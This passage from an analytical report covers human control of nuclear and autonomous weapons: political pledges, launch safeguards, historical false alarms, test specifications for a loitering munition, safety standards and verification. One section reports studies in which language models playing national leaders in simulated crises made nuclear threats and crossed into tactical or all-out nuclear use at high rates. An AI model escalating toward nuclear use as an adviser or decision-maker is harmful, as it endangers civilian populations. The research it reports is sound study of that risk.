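Early-warning satellites and radars inform the decision, so the word "informing" means a person must have some part in that stage. But the person could be an officer who passes on a computer's conclusion, and neither text bars AI from judging whether a flash of heat is a missile. A British policy paper of the same year promised "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, so Britain evidently expects to use some.

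On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a notable step for China, but the wording doesn't cover early warning, the choice of targets or the communications that carry the order. It also doesn't specify when a human must decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act, but a fully automatic version might satisfy the 2024 wording if a leader had switched it on beforehand.

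The US annual defence act passed in December 2024 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The policy also protects the checking of messages from commanders, which the presidents' statement does not mention. However, the provision only states policy, and it sets no limits on AI in early warning. A stricter bill from 2023, which did not pass, would have barred spending on any autonomous system that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without meaningful human control.

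*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a UN General Assembly resolution adopted on 1 December 2025, calls for human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution isn't binding and doesn't define control or oversight. It also doesn't mention early warning, which Americans usually count as part of the command system but other governments might not.

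The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The nine included Russia, Israel and North Korea, as well as the United States, Britain and France, whose own promises the resolution quotes with approval. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to a general hostility to global rules on AI, which the US delegation had expressed in response to a companion resolution.

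The latest American promise is broader and vaguer. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A nuclear strike is surely a major military action, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

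On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). Speakers at a forum held beforehand warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis, even if a human still makes the decision (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). None of the promises addresses this problem.

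### From the order to the launch

Behind the promises are older controls made of steel, paper and procedure. The American system for land-based missiles is the best known:

1. Satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track what follows. Officers judge whether the attack is real and call the president.
2. The president decides. Advisers may object, but nobody else has to agree.
3. An officer at the Pentagon reads out a challenge code, and the president answers from a card.
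4. The command centre sends the launch crews a coded message that identifies the war plan and contains the codes to unlock the missiles.
5. Two officers in an underground launch centre each check the message against sealed codes, which they keep in a safe with two locks.
6. They enter the unlocking code and turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second crew in another launch centre must do the same.
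7. The missile flies for about half an hour, and nobody can call it back.

The two-person rule governs access to nuclear weapons as well as the use of launch keys. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, even to repair it, and each person must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

Coded locks, known as permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops held some of them. Modern versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

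Locks work only if people use them properly, though, and each added lock that makes an unwanted launch less likely also makes an intended launch less certain. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force disputed this. Britain's missile submarines can launch without a code from outside, because an enemy might destroy the government before it could send one.

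Preventing accidents requires different protection. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. A simple switch kept it from exploding. Newer warheads have several such barriers, including sensors that block arming until the weapon has experienced the acceleration of a real flight.

| Control | Unauthorised use | Accident | Mistaken order from the real leader |
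|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Stops one person acting alone, but not two acting together | Helps, since a second person may catch a handling error | No, unless someone refuses to obey |
| Coded lock | Stops thieves, and crews without the code | Little help | No, because the order comes with the code |
| Authentication of orders | Stops forged orders | Helps to keep a drill message from passing as real | No |
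| Flight sensors and safety switches | Some help against tampering | Yes | No |

The last column is worrying because it shows that these controls check only whether the order is real, not whether the president's reasons for it are. If the president believes a false warning in step 1, the rest of the system will very reliably carry out the mistake.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at two other command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. A land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched missile perhaps 10 to 15.

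The pattern looked like a real attack to the officers on duty because it came from a realistic training scenario that had got into the live computers. They checked it by contacting the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alert after about six minutes. The military later built a separate facility so that it would no longer test software on the live system.

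The Soviet case was harder. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported to a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. If it was, they had less than half an hour before the missiles hit, and ground radars would not detect them for much of that time.

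Most of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his later interviews. He was an engineer and knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. He had also learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. Staff watching the satellites' optical image could not see a missile. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been no more than 50 percent sure. He then had to wait to see whether the radars would detect any missiles, and they detected none. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

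Petrov had no missiles to launch, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war single-handed may be overstated. But his superiors would have had less time to doubt it, and the two sides were deeply suspicious of each other. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

#### Doubt, sensors and time

A short calculation shows why doubt was reasonable. If *a* is the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false alarm, and a real attack always sets off the alarm, then

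*chance that an alarm is real = a ÷ (a + f)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000 on an ordinary day and that the warning system gives one false alarm a year. An alarm then has about a 0.4% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100 each day, the same alarm has about a 78% chance of being real. An officer who is right to distrust an alarm in a quiet year could therefore be wrong to distrust it in a crisis, so doubt alone is a poor safeguard when one is most needed.

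Adding a second sensor works better. If a separate radar that is wrong 1% of the time detects nothing, the chance of an attack in the crisis falls from 78% to about 4%. This works only if the sensors are independent. In 1979, the displays at four command centres matched because they were all showing the same bad data.

Time matters as much as radar, which can't help once the leader has decided. Nuclear states can give leaders more time by keeping some missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, because a leader who can still retaliate later has less reason to launch immediately. AI that summarises the warning faster could leave leaders more time to think, or it could lead them to expect a faster decision.

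The record is biased because historians can study only the false alarms that people survived. Two good outcomes therefore can't show how often an officer in Petrov's position would make the wrong decision.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the technology behind chatbots, would handle such decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side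 whose action was replaced knew that this had happened.

The most widely repeated result, from King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Signalling starts with alerts and posturing, so this isn't the rate at which they used the weapons, but that rate was also high. Claude crossed the threshold for using smaller, tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

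All-out nuclear war happened three times, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step (a final nuclear warning in one, an expanded nuclear campaign in the other), and the accident rule turned it into all-out war. A leader who stops just short of all-out war can still end up in one by accident.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

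Jensen and colleagues used a much larger and simpler test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied details such as which country was deciding. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose one of five options: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

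Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of these answers, and Claude never did. Threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not show that a model is restrained.

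The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the difference is that a model has many chances to use them in a single game. A model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon at least once in about 27% of games of average length (16 turns), which is still well below Payne's 64% to 86%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the study designs, since Payne's games built up over many turns and always ended with a winner, while each of Jensen's questions stood alone.

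Neither study shows what a government's own system would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and some models rejected all the listed options when allowed to. Payne ran only a few games, and stronger models have since replaced those in both studies. No one is known to be planning to let a chatbot launch missiles, but Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

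An AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next could push a leader either way, and automation bias may make the leader trust whichever answer comes first. A sensible minimum would be to put each question to the model many times and show the leader how the answers vary. Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control wouldn't require this.

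### What could carry over to conventional weapons

The world has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Ukraine alone builds millions of drones a year and uses many of them within weeks. A control that takes two people an hour per weapon is therefore easy to apply to nuclear warheads but unworkable for drones.

Of the controls on nuclear weapons, authentication carries over best to drones. Software can check a coded signature in a fraction of a second, so every drone could reject forged orders, including a forged change to its search area. The abort command needs the same protection, or the enemy could forge it and call off the attack.

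Coded locks suit large missiles and munitions in storage. For a drone, a code that arms the warhead only within a certain area and during a certain hour would be more useful, and would also make a stolen drone less dangerous. Distributing fresh codes to thousands of small units at the front would be difficult, and soldiers under fire would have a strong incentive to set them all to zeros. Flight sensors don't require anyone to distribute codes, and many conventional fuzes already stay safe until the weapon has left its launcher.

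The two-person rule could apply to planned strikes. A ten-minute review by a second person of each of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran would have taken 2,250 hours, or about 281 eight-hour shifts, which a large military can staff. The rule could also cover rarer decisions that affect many engagements, such as widening a search area or switching a ship's gun to automatic fire. It can't cover each shot by that gun, because the crew may have only seconds to act.

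Most of the wrongful strikes described so far were authorised. The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab had the authority to do so, so a lock, a valid code and two keys would not have stopped it. A second person helps with that kind of mistake only by looking at different evidence, as the officers did in 1979 when they rang the radar sites. Waiting is harder to copy in conventional war, because a nuclear power with submarines at sea can hold back and still retaliate later, while a commander whose town is under rocket fire loses more people the longer it takes to check the lorry.

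## Writing and testing a control requirement

Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, people should be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner". The draft gives no figure, so a munition that responds in a second and one that takes a minute could both satisfy it. A weapon can fail a requirement only if the drafters specify who must know or do what, within what time, under what conditions and with what probability, and name the test that would show whether the weapon meets it.

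In the earlier override example, an operator needed 13 seconds to notice a boy on a bicycle and decide to abort, and the munition needed two more to receive the command and turn away. The army trains the operator and a manufacturer builds the munition, so a single clause covering all 15 seconds would let each blame the other. Two clauses work better:

- The operator must send the abort command within 13 seconds of a person coming into view near the target, by day and by night, in at least 90% of attempts. The army tests this by surprising trained crews on a simulator.
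- The munition must turn away or disarm if the operator sends the command when it is at least 120 metres from the target, which is two seconds' flight at 60 metres a second. It may fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts. The manufacturer tests this, and the army repeats the test.

The conditions can change the figures. If a jammer beside the target blocks commands within 300 metres, the operator must send the command while the weapon is at least 360 metres from the target, because the weapon travels 60 metres in the second the signal takes to arrive.

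Separate clauses also show where to spend money. Together, these two give about a 90% chance of an abort in time. A radio link that failed one-tenth as often would raise that by less than 0.1 percentage points, while operators who succeeded 95% of the time would raise it by about five points.

Engineers in other fields already write requirements like this. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an abnormal condition "within the time needed to prevent a hazardous event", which ties the time limit to the harm. It also requires at least two independent operator actions to override a software function. Requiring two actions makes sense for approving a strike but not for aborting it, because an accidental abort usually wastes a munition, while a delayed abort can kill the boy.

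### A specification for one munition

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, UNIDIR, 2026) suggests that planners start from an intended use and work back to the technical requirements. It provides scenarios and legal questions but deliberately gives no answers, so users still have to choose the numbers in their requirements.

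Suppose an army wants a loitering munition to search open desert for armoured vehicles. The munition can fly for two hours, chooses its own targets and dives from 1,500 metres at 60 metres a second. An operator sees each target before the dive and can reject it, but the munition doesn't need the operator's approval to attack. The specification below is invented, though several of its figures come from the earlier examples.

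| Clause | Who must know or do what, and when | Required result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target picture | The operator sees the target, the age of the picture and a list of objects the software confuses with armour, at least a minute before the dive | Operators reject at least 80% of wrong targets | Crews catch 87 of 100 planted cases |
| 2. Recognition | The munition ignores civilian vehicles and armoured ambulances | It picks no more than 1 in 1,000 of those it passes | 3,000 recorded approaches without an error, in each of four conditions |
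| 3. Time limit | A separate timer disarms the munition two hours after a person last checked the area for civilians | No more than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 bench runs without a failure |
| 4. Area | The munition strikes only inside the area the commander set | No more than 1 breach in 1,000 missions | 3,000 simulated missions with false navigation signals, and 60 real flights, without a breach |
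| 5. Operator's abort | The operator sends the command within 13 seconds of a person appearing | 90% of attempts | 96 of 100 surprise trials, spread over 50 operators |
| 6. Munition's abort | The munition turns away or disarms on a command sent from 120 metres or more | No more than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 bench trials and 60 dives with dummy warheads, without a failure |
| 7. Lost link or poor view | If this happens before the operator has seen the target, the munition circles for two minutes without attacking, then disarms and lands where the commander chose. If it happens later, the munition may attack that target only | No more than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated losses without a failure |
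| 8. Operator's load | One operator supervises at most three munitions, with one dive at a time and watches of an hour at most | No exceptions | Crews take tests 1 and 5 with three munitions in the air, and auditors check duty rosters |
| 9. Commander | A named commander knows the munition's main failures and signs for its use in that place | 18 of 20 questions right | An examination every year and after each major update |
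| 10. Record | The munition transmits the target picture, its match score and every command before impact | 99% of strikes | 300 trials without a missing record |

The four conditions are day and night, each with and without blowing dust. If the link works only in calm air, the munition fails.

Clause 2 includes armoured ambulances because their tracks or heavy wheels and thick sides may make them fit the target profile as closely as a troop carrier does. One question in the compendium is whether developers have trained a weapon on locally relevant emblems, such as the red crescent as well as the red cross. The recordings should include both emblems.

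Clause 7 covers a poor view as well as a lost link, because test results are of little use if the munition can't detect when it has left the tested conditions. Persi Paoli and colleagues raise the same problem in a scenario about a convoy with armoured escorts near a canal bridge. In the favourable version, there is little civilian traffic and the escorts are easy to recognise. In the adverse version, civilian cars mix with the convoy, army lorries look like commercial ones and electronic interference produces duplicate tracks. An army that tested only under the favourable conditions would know little about how the weapon performs under the adverse ones.

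### The same munition over a town

Now suppose the tanks drive into a town. The munition and its software are unchanged, but several clauses have to be much stricter.

The recognition clause fails first. Over the desert, the munition might pass one civilian lorry in a mission, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 0.1% chance of targeting it. Over the town, it might pass 1,000 civilian vehicles in two hours. If the errors are independent, the chance of targeting at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Reducing that to 0.1% would require an error rate of no more than about one per million vehicles. The army would need some three million trials without an error to demonstrate this, so the specification should not let the munition choose targets in a town.

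| Clause | Open desert | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Target picture | The operator can reject the target | The operator must approve one particular vehicle, and a second person must agree from separate evidence |
| Recognition | The munition picks the target | The munition only follows the approved vehicle |
| Time limit | Two hours since the last check | The operator keeps the vehicle and its surroundings in view from approval onwards |
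| Lost link | The munition may finish an attack on a target the operator has seen | The munition breaks off unless it is within 900 metres |
| Operator's load | Three munitions | One munition |

With these changes, it works much like a guided missile, though the army has paid for a searching weapon.

Some uses would still be too dangerous. Anyone who appears in the last 15 seconds of the dive is beyond the operator's help. By the earlier formula for arrivals, the chance of this stays below 5% only if people come near the target less often than once every 292 seconds on average. The commander must therefore refuse to use the munition if any of the following is true:

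- People come near the target more often than about once every five minutes.
- Nobody knows who is inside the buildings that the blast or fragments could reach.
- The video is likely to fail before the munition is within 900 metres.
- The army hasn't tested the munition and its crews in a town.

The usual legal duties also apply, so passing every clause doesn't make an attack lawful.

### Who would reject which clause

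The table shows which of the clauses supporters of the four positions would probably reject, judging by their public arguments.

| Clause | A person judges each attack | Fixed limits and supervision | The commander chooses | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target picture, desert | **Reject:** silence lets the strike go ahead | Accept | Accept | Accept if the link works |
| 3. Two-hour limit | **Reject:** too long for one judgement | Accept | **Reject** the fixed figure | Accept |
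| 5. Operator's abort | Accept | Accept | **Reject** the fixed figure | Accept |
| 7. Lost link, desert | Accept | **Reject** attacks that no one can cancel | **Reject** the fixed default | **Reject:** jamming stops the search |
| 8. Operator's load | Accept | Accept | **Reject** the fixed number | **Reject:** too many operators |
| 10. Record | Accept | Accept | **Reject** if outsiders can demand it | Accept |
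| Approval in a town | Accept | Accept | **Reject** as a universal rule | **Reject** if the machine makes fewer errors |

The other clauses are less controversial, because even an army that wants full autonomy does not want a munition that attacks ambulances or leaves its area. Russia would probably object to all ten clauses in a treaty, though it could adopt similar ones for its own forces. Some opponents of killing by machine would reject the whole specification, because an attack on a tank can kill its crew and they object to machines killing people however low the error rate.

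The compendium also quotes an ICRC recommendation to use autonomous weapons only where "civilians and civilian objects are not present". By that standard, a 96% chance that nobody has arrived since the last check is not enough to justify even the desert version. Supporters of fixed limits could therefore object to it even though its targets, armoured vehicles, are military by nature.

### What a clean test shows

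A munition that passes 3,000 trials without a failure may still fail one day. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers call this the rule of three.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
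|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

The 60 live dives in clause 6 therefore show only that the complete munition probably fails less than 5% of the time. The 3,000 bench trials support the stricter figure, but they test the receiver and disarming circuit without the wind or vibration of a real dive. An army can rarely afford 3,000 live dives, so it relies on an engineering argument that the bench trials resemble real flight.

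The same reasoning explains why crews must catch 87 of 100 planted cases when the requirement is 80%. A crew whose true rate was exactly 80% would catch 87 or more only about one time in 20.

The test can also reject good weapons. A munition that fails once in 3,000 attempts is three times better than clause 6 requires, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%. Manufacturers will want to retest after an unlucky failure, which is reasonable if the plan allows for it by adding trials. But if a supplier may simply start again, a munition that fails once in 1,000 attempts has an even chance of passing within 14 runs of the full test. The rule should count every trial, including those from failed runs.

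The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 60 of 3,000 recorded approaches took place in fog, a test with no errors puts an upper bound of only about 5% on the error rate in fog, even though the overall bound is much lower. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 frames of one lorry are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

An enemy makes this worse because it can look for conditions that the testers left out. If it learns that the software doesn't target ambulances, it may paint red crosses on its tanks. This is unlawful, but similar deceptions have happened in war. Random sampling can't establish an upper bound on failures that an enemy is trying to cause. To look for those failures, the army needs a separate team that tries to defeat the system, though its findings don't convert neatly into a failure rate.

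### Why an update reopens the question

The 3,000 trials are evidence only about the version of the software used in them. If engineers retrained the munition to recognise a new type of tank and it began to mistake combine harvesters for that tank, the earlier results would not reveal the change.

Armies can't stop updating their AI systems. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), describes how an advantage from AI in Ukraine can disappear within months as the enemy develops countermeasures. An army that has to repeat every test for each update will either fall behind or skip the tests.

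Good design reduces the retesting needed after an update. If the timer and the disarming circuit run on separate hardware that the update can't alter, the existing evidence for them remains mostly valid. The recognition tests are easy to repeat because they use recordings. At 25 seconds each, the 12,000 approaches in clause 2 make up 83 hours of footage, which ten computers could process in a little over eight hours. But engineers who see the same recordings after every update will start to tune the software to them, so an independent tester should keep the recordings secret and replace some of them each time.

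An update can also invalidate the results of the human tests. Operators who have learned to watch for the software's mistakes about pipes on lorries may not notice its new mistakes about harvesters. Clauses 1 and 9 therefore need new tests whenever the software's typical mistakes change, even if its overall error rate has fallen.

### The American safety standard

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out how American programmes should find and reduce the hazards that military equipment poses to troops and the public. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability, and the standard generally treats anything below one in a million as "improbable". The munition would need an error rate of about one in a million to choose its own targets in the town.

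Engineers assess software differently because its probability of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be derived from past records. They instead consider how much control the software has and whether anything independent of it has time to intervene. These factors, combined with the severity of the possible harm, determine how thoroughly they must examine the software.

| Level | What the software does | Work required if a failure could kill |
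|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or shows a warning on which an operator must act at once | The same as level 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with independent back-ups | The same, without analysis of the code |
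| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

The munition arguably belongs at level 2 early in its dive and at level 1 once the operator can no longer stop it. Slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, use a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that lead to an accident, to show that a single software failure is enough to cause one at level 1. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) summarises the principle as more effort for more autonomy. But when the failure could kill someone, levels 1 and 2 require the same work, so adding an abort button does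 not reduce what the developer must do.

Requiring a person to approve each strike could move the software to level 3 and remove the need to analyze its code. Skipping that analysis is justified only if the approval is a real safeguard. Level 3 requires redundant and independent mechanisms, and an officer who sees only the software's label isn't independent of the software. The lower levels also cover software that only informs people, so engineers can apply the standard to targeting aids that fall outside the UN characterization.

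The standard also ranks remedies. Removing the hazard by design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce it, then engineered safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where people could die. By this ranking, a timer that disarms the munition is better than a message telling the operator that time is up, which is better than a line in the manual. If reports that staff ignored warnings before the strike on the Minab school are right, the strike is a good example of why warnings rank below engineered safety devices.

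Its weakness is that it mostly checks whether engineers did the work, not how often the weapon will go wrong. A programme can skip the required analysis if it records the risk as high and the right official formally accepts that risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also argues that the standard gives little detail on specific remedies for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry. The standard is a useful complement to the trials in the specification, because careful analysis of the code can find faults that 3,000 trials happen to miss.

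American guidance is still developing. A plan presented at a National Defense Industrial Association event in 2023 set out steps towards MIL-STD-882F, a successor to MIL-STD-882E. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve the munition for use in the desert but prohibit it in the town. The specification gives the reviewer a firmer basis for this decision than a manufacturer's assurance, and the reviewer can make each figure in it a condition of use.

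Goussac and Boulanin describe two large gaps in the duty. It binds only the parties to the protocol, and the protocol doesn't define "new". A munition with a different warhead is fairly clearly new, but it is much less clear whether retraining a munition's recognition software makes it new. Software that suggests targets may not count as a "weapon, means or method of warfare".

A state could close the second gap by listing the changes that trigger another review. For the invented munition, the list would include any change to its target profile, its recognition software, its response to a lost link or the places where the army may use it. Correcting a spelling on the operator's screen wouldn't require a review, but changing the colour of the word "target" to green might, if crews approve more strikes as a result.

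Stop Killer Robots notes that reviews are already legally required and wants a new treaty to make all the measures that prevent harm binding. That would help with states outside the protocol, but governments usually keep their reviews secret, and the treaty wouldn't change that. A review before purchase also can't establish whether a commander will later send the munition somewhere unsuitable.

### Putting the requirement in the contract

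An army has the most influence over a weapon's design before buying it. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that militaries write "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they ask for bids, because adding safeguards later is difficult. They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. A concept note for a SIPRI event, posted on the UNODA page for the 2026 Geneva talks, also places decisions about human-machine interaction at this stage.

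With the specification in the contract, a supplier whose munition fails clause 6 doesn't get paid. The army needs its own testers, or independent ones, to know whether it has failed. Goussac and Boulanin warn against relying on suppliers' assurances, and describe several attempts to build something better:

- Britain issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024. In November 2025 it began a trial of the AI Model Arena, a platform that compares models against defence benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.
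- The United States planned standard contract language in 2022 on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system can't meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. The report finds it unclear how this guidance works under the shorter timetables that the Pentagon now wants.
- Ukraine lets units buy directly from an online market with more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public.

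Fast procurement is the main threat to control requirements. Britain's new procurement model aims to deliver a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improve it later. This is a sensible way to buy software, provided that the minimum includes the control clauses. If a munition reaches troops in March and its abort function is due in September, they will have the weapon for six months without that function.

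Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continuously over a network. The contract should let the army refuse an update until it has passed the tests. Otherwise, the version in the munition may no longer be the one the army accepted.

Engineering bodies can supply some of the common language. According to iTeh's *New Systems Engineering Standard Enhances Defence Programs* (2026), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the engineers' association IEEE published a standard in February on managing defence systems throughout their lives. An IEEE research group on autonomy in defence has produced a framework for the human decisions at each stage. The standard and the framework help an army organise the work and assign responsibility, but the army must still decide how many failures it will accept.

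### How states could check on each other

Inspectors can count missile silos and measure a warhead's radiation, but they can't tell by looking at a munition whether it needs an operator's approval to attack, because that may depend on one software setting. Even if a state shows them the code, it can load a different version after they leave. Software that requires approval also proves little about how carefully operators check targets, since an operator may approve every one after a two-second glance.

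Most ideas for verification therefore depend on records. The simplest is for each army to keep logs and investigate its own strikes. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what measures ensure that a system documents how it prioritised targets, so that the state can investigate alleged violations. Arguello's 2026 policy brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, also emphasises auditability and communication between states about incidents. Internal logs would help an honest army find its mistakes, but a foreign government would have to rely on that army's own account of what they contain.

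In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to detect changes to such logs. The army would record what the operator saw and did in each attack, then compute a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone edits the record. An international body would hold the fingerprint while the army kept the record secret. If another state later challenged a strike, the army would hand over the record and inspectors would check that it matched the fingerprint.

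This deals well with later edits to the record. It doesn't prove that the record was true when the army made it, because someone could have fed the system false video or had a clerk press the approval button. A state can also refuse to release an embarrassing record, though the refusal would be suspicious.

Missing records are a bigger problem. Jamming will destroy some of them, and if it destroys one in ten, an army that fires 1,000 munitions can hide up to 100 strikes by blaming jamming for the missing records. Requiring the army to deposit a fingerprint before launch would partly solve this, because it couldn't blame jamming for a missing deposit. The fingerprint could cover the software version, the search area, the time limit and the commander's name. An army might reasonably fear that the number and timing of deposits would reveal an attack, so it could submit them in daily batches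 padded with dummy entries.

Countries would also have to define the terms in their logs the same way. One army might record "approved" when an officer chose the target, while another might record it when nobody vetoed the target. In 2025, Brazil proposed using an IEEE standard for ethically driven robotics as a building block for confidence-building measures, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The standard is an ontology, which defines terms and the relations between them, so it could help states agree on what a log entry means.

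| Method | What it can catch | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal logs | Mistakes the army wants to find | Keep or alter them in secret |
| Fingerprints after each strike | Records edited later | Record false data, or blame jamming for gaps |
| Fingerprints before launch | Limits rewritten after a bad strike | Launch some munitions without registering them |
| Demonstrations on a test range | A munition that can't abort at all | Use different software in war |

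Physical evidence can support the logs. If investigators find numbered wreckage in a village 12 kilometres outside the area the army registered, they have good evidence of a breach without seeing any source code. They can also check the time of impact and the type of target, and an unregistered serial number would be suspicious too. Investigators can't tell from the wreckage whether the operator looked at the picture, so they would still need the army's own record to check that clause.
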